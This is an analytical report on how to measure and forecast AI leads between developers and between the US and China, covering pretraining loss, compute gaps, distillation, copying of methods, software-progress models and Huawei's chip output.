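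Kaplan explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A loss of 0.90 per token, for example, is only about 0.23 per character if tokens average four characters. This difference in units is easy to correct if both companies state their units. It also doesn't affect the formula, because converting L and E to another unit leaves the ratio unchanged.

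The difference in test text is the harder problem. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) says that both companies test on their own code, but one codebase can be much more predictable than another. The same model might have a loss of 0.4 on repetitive configuration files and 1.1 on experimental research code. Each test also has its own E, k and γ, so no single conversion factor would put both companies' losses on one scale.

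Outsiders can still compare the shapes of the two curves. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling earlier, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Anthropic's loss fell by 11% from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while OpenAI's fell by about 1% from GPT-4 to o3, over a similar period.

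The two companies look much more alike over a longer period. Between mid-2024 and November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell 19%, from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.732 for its internal model. Anthropic's also fell 19%, from 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.225. If E makes up the same share of the loss on both tests and γ is the same, their effective compute grew by about the same factor. Neither condition is certain, and equal growth would not show which company was ahead in 2024.

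### Capability that loss leaves out

Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning, so it cannot reflect anything that reinforcement learning adds. The table compares loss with scores on Anthropic's index. The Claude losses were measured on Anthropic's test and the others on OpenAI's.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
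| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, which fits Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. The formula therefore gives them equal effective compute for any E and γ, although o1 scores 15.5 points higher. Ivanov cites Epoch AI's estimate that the frontier rises by 16.6 points a year. If a point on Anthropic's version of the index is worth about the same, loss doesn't reflect roughly 11 months of progress in this case. Loss also ranks GPT-4.5 above o3, but o3 scores 12 points higher.

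The same problem would affect a comparison with Chinese developers. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a base model, so they would have the same pretraining loss, even though only R1 matched o1.

Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in open reasoning models does not appear in pretraining loss. He studied 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The frontier for open reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress did not appear in the loss. Two open models with the same loss but release dates a year apart would differ by about half a year of frontier progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result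 carries over to closed models.

At OpenAI, improvements in loss and capability have even sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an acceleration in capability to the arrival of reasoning models, which use more reinforcement learning and think for longer. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat then. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index showed a matching acceleration.

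Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December, in a note that had less review than METR's usual reports. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they generate while working on a problem. Improving at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's earlier progress came mostly from better use of output tokens and its recent progress more from pretraining, capability could have risen steadily throughout. Techkoll reports this as a hypothesis. Testing it would require scores for each model at several fixed output limits.

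### What a shared test would need

To measure a lead using loss, developers would have to test their models on the same text, which none of them had used in training. OpenAI's and Anthropic's codebases would be unsuitable, because each company's models may have learned its coding habits from similar code. Ivanov used text that appeared after all 19 models' knowledge cutoffs. A third party could also keep the test text secret.

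The text should also cover many subjects. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss separately on 546 domains of English and code, because a low loss in one domain does not guarantee a low loss in another. With such a test, an analyst could see whether a company led only in code. The analyst would have to measure loss in a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as loss per character, so that a company couldn't gain or lose merely by splitting text differently.

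Developers would also have to agree on which version of a model to test. Kaplan points out that a company can raise its loss without weakening the finished product, for instance by changing how it reduces the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) at the end of pretraining. Extra training objectives or an unfamiliar text format can have the same effect. Kaplan worries that companies would do this to stay under a limit, but ordinary differences in training methods could also distort a comparison. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss but could be arbitrarily capable.

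Outsiders can run such a test on open models, but they need the developer's help to run it on closed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to host independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could also test unreleased models, which matters because both companies' internal models have lower losses than any model they sell.

With a shared test, an analyst could measure a lead in pretraining without E or γ by looking up when the leader first reached the follower's loss. For example, if a follower scored 0.250 on Anthropic's test in November 2026, it would be seven months behind, because Mythos Preview reached that level in April. This method works poorly where the leader's loss fell slowly. On OpenAI's test, a loss of 0.91 would match GPT-4, from March 2023, but the first model in the table to reach 0.90 was GPT-4.5, from February 2025. An error of 0.01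 could therefore change the estimated lead by almost two years.

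## Why observed lags are shorter than compute gaps imply

If training compute grows three- to fivefold a year, a tenfold compute gap implies a lead of 17 to 25 months. American developers have had roughly a tenfold compute advantage over Chinese ones. Yet since 2023 Chinese models have trailed by an average of only seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI measures this lag by finding how long before a Chinese model's release an American model had reached the same score. This is a fair test of compute because Ho and colleagues developed the index's method without assuming anything about how capability depends on compute.

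The newest lags are near the bottom of the range. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 was about five months behind in July 2026. Epoch AI finds that the best open models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Catching up would take longer than that. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and a follower improving at that rate would need seven months to gain 8 points.

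### What software progress leaves to explain

Software progress shortens the implied lead over any follower. With the extended formula, an analyst can also use an observed lag to calculate how much more efficient the follower must be than the leader. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency triples, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, or about 4.6-fold in seven months. A follower seven months behind then has a little over a fifth of the leader's effective compute. If it has a tenth of the leader's training compute, it must get 2.2 times as much out of each FLOP as the leader does.

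| Software progress per year | Lead implied by a tenfold gap | Follower's advantage needed for a 7-month lag | Needed for a 4-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 months | 4.2× | 6.1× |
| 3× | 10.6 months | 2.2× | 4.2× |
| 6× | 8.4 months | 1.5× | 3.3× |
| 10× | 7.3 months | 1.1× | 2.8× |

If software improves tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess for all of training, that progress explains almost all of the average lag. If it improves more slowly, followers would need a further advantage, perhaps twofold or threefold, to explain the rest. The higher estimates of software progress rest partly on benchmark scores like those used to measure the lag, so they can't show on their own which case is right.

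Followers can lag by less than their compute gap implies only if something helps them more than it helps leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs does this. It considers whether a developer with a tenth of the compute can compete at the frontier, which is harder than staying seven months behind.

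### Copying methods

Knowing that something works makes it much easier to reproduce. An academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, within seven months, although they knew only the broad outline of its design. Their system, RoseTTAFold, scored 80% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, using about half the training compute. After OpenAI announced o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. Epoch AI has heard informally that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks.

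Copying could also make the lag depend more on how long it takes to reproduce a method than on compute. A follower that learns of a method on the day a model comes out must still work out the details and train a new model, and the training alone might take three months. If the leader's improvement came from the method and not from a larger training run, the follower would be four or five months behind whether the leader had three times its compute or thirty times. The shortest lag for Chinese models, four months, is about what one would expect from fast copying.

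But leaders can copy too, and Chinese developers make this easy by publishing their designs. Researchers also move in both directions. Epoch AI cites a study of other industries, which found that a company's market value rose by 2 to 3% when companies with similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. Market value isn't directly comparable with training efficiency, but an effect of this size doesn't suggest that copying could make up for a tenfold gap. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not let them skip the research.

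Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying gives followers anything close to a tenfold advantage. A twofold advantage is more plausible and, combined with threefold software progress, would explain nearly all of the average lag.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation is the factor most likely to help followers more than leaders, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek showed how little training it can take when it released R1. It used R1 to generate about 800,000 examples, roughly 4 billion tokens, and trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them. The table gives the trained models' scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA Diamond.

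| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The distilled models reached their GPQA scores with several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models, and their MATH scores with at least hundreds of times less. These results differ so much that relying on either test would be risky. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 95% as high as R1 on MATH but only 69% as high on GPQA, which requires more knowledge.

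How much compute distillation saves also depends on which stages of training the analyst counts. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on one pass through 4 billion tokens takes less than 8 × 10^20 FLOP, under 1% of what R1's reinforcement learning probably took. But distillation replaced only the reinforcement learning, not the pretraining. Alibaba had already pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter model, slightly more than DeepSeek used to pretrain R1's base model.

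Tests that cover more subjects suggest smaller but still substantial savings. Olmo 3, a fully open American model, beat the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, which means a sixth of the compute by the 6ND formula. Distillation was only one part of the recipe, so it reduced compute by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distills from larger ones, may have several times fewer parameters than those larger models. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do clearly worse on some benchmarks.

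Followers may have obtained far more text than they need for distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and says MiniMax alone had at least 10 million exchanges with it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests about 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that length, 10 million exchanges would contain 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of the same practice in September 2026. The agencies said distillation had let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it put at $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

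If the agencies are right about the distillation, some of the model's ability came from compute that another company paid for. DeepSeek's figure could still be an accurate price for its final run, since the chip-hours it reported fit the model's size and training data.

Distillation has limits that matter more as a follower gets closer to the frontier. Smaller student models keep less of their teacher's ability, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of skills. Leaders can also keep their strongest models to themselves or sell them only to chosen customers. Reasoning across many kinds of tasks usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower still needs the environments and compute for it.

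Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. Distillation, copying and invention together probably still leave followers short of the frontier, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that. If followers have distilled on the scale their accusers describe, the reduction from distillation is more than enough to explain why the lag is only seven months.

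### Putting more of the compute into final runs

Leaders use much of their compute to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments. A follower with few customers can put a larger share of its compute into training.

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's total compute but uses only half of it for research and training, while the follower uses 90%. The gap in R&D compute is then 5.6-fold. If the leader puts 9.6% of its R&D compute into final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, and the follower puts in 12.3%, as Z.ai did, the gap in final runs is 4.3-fold. If the follower instead puts in 22.6%, as MiniMax did, the gap is 2.4-fold. At 4.5-fold annual growth and with no software progress, the implied lead falls from 18 months to 12 with Z.ai's share and 7 with MiniMax's.

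Followers may put a larger share of their compute into final training runs than leaders do, which is a good reason not to convert a ratio of chips or spending directly into a lead in capability. This explains less about China, because the gap in final runs is also large. On Epoch AI's trends, the largest Chinese runs were about 8.4 times smaller than those elsewhere in January 2025, and that comparison already includes any benefit from concentrating compute. There is also little evidence that followers in general concentrate their compute much more than leaders do.

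### Benchmarks that favor followers

The observed lag might be shorter than the real one because common tests don't measure what leaders do better. For recent Chinese models, the observed lag depends heavily on the test.

| Measure | Chinese model | Lag behind American models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi-K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| ECI | Kimi-K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
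| Epoch AI's index of cyber skills | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Kimi-K3, July 2026 | more than 7 months |

scaling01, who calculated both of the shorter lags, prefers the ECI to the index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Tests of agents and short coding tasks make up 58% of the latter, and it doesn't adjust for how difficult each test is. Moonshot's own announcement is even less useful for an overall comparison. Of the 35 benchmarks it reported, 24 test vision or work as an agent, and none test cyber skills, advanced mathematics or the handling of very long texts. The cyber figure in the table comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* and refers to the best open model, made by Z.ai.

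Human votes make the gap look smaller still. Stanford HAI's yearly AI report (2026) gives ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people choose between two anonymous answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, Alibaba's had 1,449 and DeepSeek's had 1,424. The ratings work like those in chess, so voters should prefer Anthropic's model to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time. The vote between GPT-5 and its mini version is almost as lopsided, which suggests that such votes don't separate strong models well.

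Cyber tests are informative because leading developers filter their models' answers to cyber questions, which makes those skills hard to distill. On long, difficult exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, although Z.ai's own coding results put it close to Opus 4.8, which was released six months after Opus 4.5. scaling01 takes this as a sign that Chinese developers distill American models and train heavily for popular tests, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. Z.ai's models can still be strong at cyber tasks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

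Measuring by release dates also shortens the observed lag. American developers test more thoroughly for safety before a release, which scaling01 thinks could add another month to the true gap, and they sometimes keep stronger models for internal use. But even the hardest tests in the table show lags of around seven months. The choice of benchmark can explain several months of disagreement between observers, but not the difference between seven months and 17.

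### Whether Chinese developers are simply more efficient

Some analysts think Chinese developers owe their position mainly to better engineering. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group told Osmonbekov that limits on chips forced them to find algorithms that cut the compute needed for attention by an order of magnitude, while American developers initially just used more compute. Epoch AI accepts part of this argument. A developer with small runs can more easily risk trying an untested method, because a failure wastes less compute. DeepSeek's researchers have produced widely admired techniques, including a more compact form of attention and a simpler form of reinforcement learning.

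Two open models that OpenAI and Alibaba released within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2025 also provide some direct evidence, because their estimated training compute was almost the same. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took an estimated 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 139.6 on the ECI. The reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B took an estimated 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 145.3. The 5.7-point gap is equivalent to nearly five months of frontier progress. However, the 90% intervals for the scores overlap slightly, and OpenAI may not have used its best methods in a model it released openly.

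More efficient attention reduces training compute less than Burke's figure suggests, because attention accounts for only a few percent of most pretraining compute. It saves much more when a model processes long documents for customers. Another of Osmonbekov's examples also concerns running costs. The software company Larridin estimates that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the price of American models. A model can be cheap to use for many reasons, including its size and the seller's profit margin, so a low price isn't evidence that it was cheap to train.

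Epoch AI suspects that the developers with the most compute also invent more new methods. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Testing whether a method still works in a large run takes a lot of compute, and some methods help most in large runs. Pay also matters, since junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

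The largest statistical comparison does not support the efficiency argument. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted an equation to 809 models released up to March 2025. It predicts each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from training compute, release period and developer. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did. The same equation implies that Alibaba's Qwen team was about 7 times as efficient as small developers, Anthropic about 9 times and OpenAI about 10 times.

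These estimates are too rough to rank the companies. For OpenAI, one standard error is a factor of more than seven, and the compute figures for many closed models are outsiders' guesses. The study also excludes reasoning models, including R1, the main evidence for DeepSeek's efficiency. The study is better evidence that efficiency varies widely within each country than that either country is ahead.

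### More compute without a better model

Ranking American developers by training compute often doesn't match their ranking by capability, even though they have similar access to chips and talent, so compute alone doesn't determine capability. The table pairs Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with ECI scores.

| Model | Release | Training compute in FLOP | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
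| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |

Grok 3 was trained with more than ten times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a week later. If both developers had equally good software, improving threefold a year, that gap would imply a lead of 11 months, or about 13 points. Grok 3 instead scored 3 points lower than Claude. The intervals for the two scores overlap, so Claude may not have been better, but a 13-point advantage for Grok is far outside them.

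The compute figures could be wrong. Epoch AI warns that its estimate for Grok 4 depends on vague public statements by xAI, and the estimate for GPT-5 is equally speculative. The ratio between the two is nearly eight here, while Ho's review put it at about five. The figures for the February pair are better supported, because Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

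OpenAI's own models, too, show that more training compute doesn't always produce a more capable model. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 is much more capable than GPT-4.5 even though its training run was very likely smaller, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

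Extra pretraining compute still helped GPT-4.5. According to tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the model had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and performed at least as well as expected from earlier models. Meanwhile, developers had found ways to improve models with less compute in later stages of training. Models from mid-2024, such as GPT-4o, were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and about as good or better. A rival could therefore match the gains from extra pretraining without using as much compute.

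Mertens and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. They compare Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5 and attribute the whole improvement to a 5,000-fold increase in compute. That ratio depends on an outside estimate of 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, its total was nearer 2 × 10^26, and in their equation scale would account for about three quarters of the improvement. Compute remained the largest factor when they dropped such estimates from the data. But the study ends just as reasoning models become common, so it mostly describes the period when compute worked well as a measure.

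Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier with less than a third of the compute estimated for Grok 3. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that compute reflects the pace of the frontier less accurately than outsiders expect.

Comparing countries by their largest training runs also exaggerates the gap when the largest run was inefficient. If Kimi-K3 took about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a rough guess, then Grok 4 took 28 times as much, which implies a lead of 27 months if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Claude Opus 4.8 is a better comparison because it was near the frontier when Kimi-K3 came out. If it took less than 10^26 FLOP, as Nesov suggests on backslashN's page, the gap is at most 5.6-fold. That implies a lead of at most 14 months on compute alone, or eight months with threefold annual software progress included.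 Kimi-K3's observed lag was about five months. Much of the apparent discrepancy for Chinese developers may come from comparing them with the largest American run instead of the best American model.

### Telling a bad conversion from a bad measure

Compute can still track capability even if the leads it implies are always too long. If every implied lead were two and a half times the observed one, compute would still rank developers correctly, and an analyst could correct the implied leads by using a faster growth rate. But no growth rate can account for a model that scores higher than another with a tenth of the compute. In that case, either the estimates are wrong or the developers differ in efficiency.

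A single reversal is weak evidence because efficiency varies so much from model to model. Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after controlling for developer and release period. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that difference is equivalent to 30 months of lead. Repeated reversals involving the same developer are stronger evidence. Grok 3 and Grok 4 both scored lower than their compute would predict, which suggests a lasting difference in efficiency between xAI and its rivals.

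Well-documented models help show whether the reversals come from errors in the compute estimates or from compute being a poor measure. If the estimates were at fault, compute should predict scores closely wherever developers publish parameter and token counts. Alibaba's two 2025 versions of Qwen3-235B have the same estimated training compute, but the April version scored 139.4 and the July version 145.3, a difference equal to five months of frontier progress. The estimate is reliable for pretraining, so the improvement must have come from later training, which the estimate barely includes.

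Capabilities also began to improve faster when reasoning models arrived in September 2024, even though growth in the largest training runs did not speed up. The ECI frontier began to rise by 14 points a year, while models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. The relation between compute and capability that analysts had measured on earlier models therefore no longer held.

The observed Chinese lag has also diverged from the lag that training compute implies. On Epoch AI's trends, the gap in training compute would have grown from 8.4-fold in January 2025 to about 18-fold by July 2026, raising the implied lead from 17 months to 23. The observed lag stayed near the bottom of its historical range. Epoch AI tentatively attributes this to the gap in total compute, including research, not having changed much. If so, the size of final training runs has become a poor measure of the resources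 used to develop a model.

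## Using compute gaps to forecast future leads

A developer with ten times a rival's R&D compute can run far more experiments, and developers find better algorithms and data largely by experimenting. The advantage may therefore matter more for the models the developer releases in two or three years than for the ones it sells today. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes a related argument that US export controls affect a whole AI ecosystem more easily than a single training run. To forecast a lead from a compute gap, an analyst has to estimate how strongly research depends on chips and how the gap will change.

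### How chips become better software

Researchers usually test ideas for better training methods in small runs first, then in larger ones. A developer with more chips can test more ideas at once, and at larger scale. The methods that work make its next training run more effective per FLOP.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe this process with two equations:

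Y = F(s × C)

ds/dt ∝ s^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is capability, measured by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. C is training compute and s is software efficiency, so s × C is effective compute. E is the compute a developer spends on experiments. λ determines how much extra experiments speed up progress, and β determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

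If experimental compute (E) grows at a steady rate, software progress settles at λ/β times that rate, with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If experimental compute grows 4.5-fold a year, software improves about 4.2-fold a year (4.5^0.95). Their own rough estimate of software progress, based on measured time horizons, is 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37.

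Whitfill and colleagues tested one prediction of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within a family share their algorithms but differ in training compute, so the logarithm of time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A fit with one shared slope explained about 91% of the variation, although the lines flattened somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider this result decisive because it comes from only two families.

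The paper applies the model only to OpenAI, but an analyst can use the same equations for a rival. In the long run, software efficiency s is proportional to E^(λ/β), where E is experimental compute. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's experimental compute and that compute grows just as fast, its software is about 8.9 times (10^0.95) less efficient. The follower also has a tenth of the training compute, so its effective compute is about 89 times smaller. The leader's effective compute grows about 19-fold a year in this example, so the lead is about 18 months.

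That is the same lead that compute alone implies. Software progress shortens a lead only if the follower shares in it, and this follower has to discover everything itself with a tenth of the experiments. If it could copy each of the leader's methods immediately, the effective compute gap would stay tenfold and the lead would be nine months.

Software progress also depends on human researchers, whom Whitfill and colleagues add to the model in an appendix. They use an estimate that gives labor about two thirds of the weight in research and compute one third. Under this estimate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute but as many researchers has software about half as efficient as the leader's. The table assumes that compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Its second row also assumes that both research staffs grow 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has.

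| How the follower gets its software | Effective compute gap | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Its own research, which depends only on compute | 89× | 18 months |
| Its own research, with as many people as the leader | 21× | 16 months |
| Immediate copying of the leader's methods | 10× | 9 months |

Automating research could remove the follower's advantage in the second row. Automated researchers run on chips, so a developer with ten times the chips can run about ten times as many researchers and ten times as many experiments. Once automated researchers do most of the research, the effective compute gap moves back toward 89-fold.

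How soon that happens depends on how much extra labor can speed up research without extra chips. A July note by METR (2026) includes one researcher's guess that AI would have to make each researcher about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall speed of R&D, because the rest of the gain would be lost waiting for compute.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, makes the best-known argument for predicting a national lead from compute. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, told TIME that compute is arguably the biggest driver of AI progress. The group's essay *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China trails the United States by three to six months through 2028.

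The group estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, a fivefold gap, and expected little change through 2027. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and export controls made their compute about 60% more expensive. These figures suggest American companies were buying about 6.4 times as much compute, so the gap might have been growing slightly.

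If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a fivefold gap is a lead of 13 months. The AI Futures Project expects a shorter lead because progress depends on how much compute goes to a single project. It put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5 to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. In its scenario, China begins to pool its chips in 2026 and gives one national project 10% of the world's compute. The leading American company has 15 to 20%, or 1.5 to 2 times as much. At 4.5-fold growth, that gap is a lead of three to six months, although the group doesn't make this conversion itself.

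China has not visibly pooled its chips in this way. In late 2026, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek were still developing rival models. The observed lag was close to the forecast anyway, probably because Chinese developers copied American methods and trained on American models' outputs. If so, better protection of those models could lengthen the lag even if the compute gap stayed the same.

The group expects compute to matter more as AI automates research, because the supply of researchers will grow much faster than the supply of chips for their experiments. In its model, having a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, speeds up progress only 25-fold. The group concludes that having two to four times as much human talent would barely help China.

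That conclusion seems too strong. If a thousandfold increase in talent gives a 25-fold speedup, and each doubling helps by the same proportion, then two to four times the talent would make research 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. The first doublings should help even more if compute becomes a tighter limit as the workforce grows. The AI Futures Project's better reason to doubt that China will gain much from talent is that the United States recruits researchers from all over the world.

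The group thinks the length of the lead depends mainly on export controls. If enforcement is weak, it expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030, as China learns to make its own chips. It expects strict enforcement to produce a larger lead that lasts until 2035 or later. The group also concedes that if AI takes until the 2030s to transform research, China will be in a strong position, partly because it has more energy. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that closing loopholes in the controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

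### Copying and the research bottleneck

Copying is the main reason a compute gap might not turn into a lead. The AI Futures Project thinks algorithmic secrets leak so easily that the big US and Chinese companies stay within about a year of one another. It expects tighter security by 2027 or 2028 but doubts that this will stop the leaks, since very strict rules would drive researchers away. Distillation also continues. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents and job advertisements, found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

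Some evidence also suggests that copying is getting harder. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed that date. An unnamed source blamed the delay partly on American companies' improved safeguards against distillation.

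Experiments may also limit research less than the simple model assumes. Whitfill and colleagues' main equations leave out labor, so they rule out rapid progress by AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. If that did happen, the first developer to automate research could pull ahead of a rival with more chips. After that, the number of AI researchers each company could run would still depend on its chips, so a weaker bottleneck on experiments wouldn't necessarily help the follower.

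### Whether China can make enough chips

A large increase in China's chip production would narrow the compute gap more than any change in research methods, and some forecasters expect one soon. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* predicts that China's AI chips will stop depending on other countries in about 2027 or 2028. It estimates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion two years later. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Huawei expects $12 billion for all of 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. These figures are hard to reconcile with Futurum's, because four quarters at $4.73 billion would total nearly $19 billion.

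Revenue is also a poor measure of how much computing the chips can do. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, its output is equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Huawei's is equivalent to 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, that figure reaches only 6%.

Huawei's main problem is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside a chip's processor and supplies it with data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM units before US controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Domestic HBM would supply only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips that year. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory instead.

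| Epoch AI's scenario | Huawei's output in H100 equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | under 4% |
| 2026, only Chinese-made HBM | about 100,000 | about 0.5% |
| 2028, only Chinese-made HBM | about 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | about 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

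Counting only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's computing power roughly doubles as a share of Nvidia's between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM shrinks from 73-fold to 11-fold over that time, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Some people describe Huawei's share as falling from 4% to 1%, but those figures aren't comparable, because the 4% includes stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory, while the 1% counts only Chinese-made HBM. The Council on Foreign Relations does project a decline, from 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

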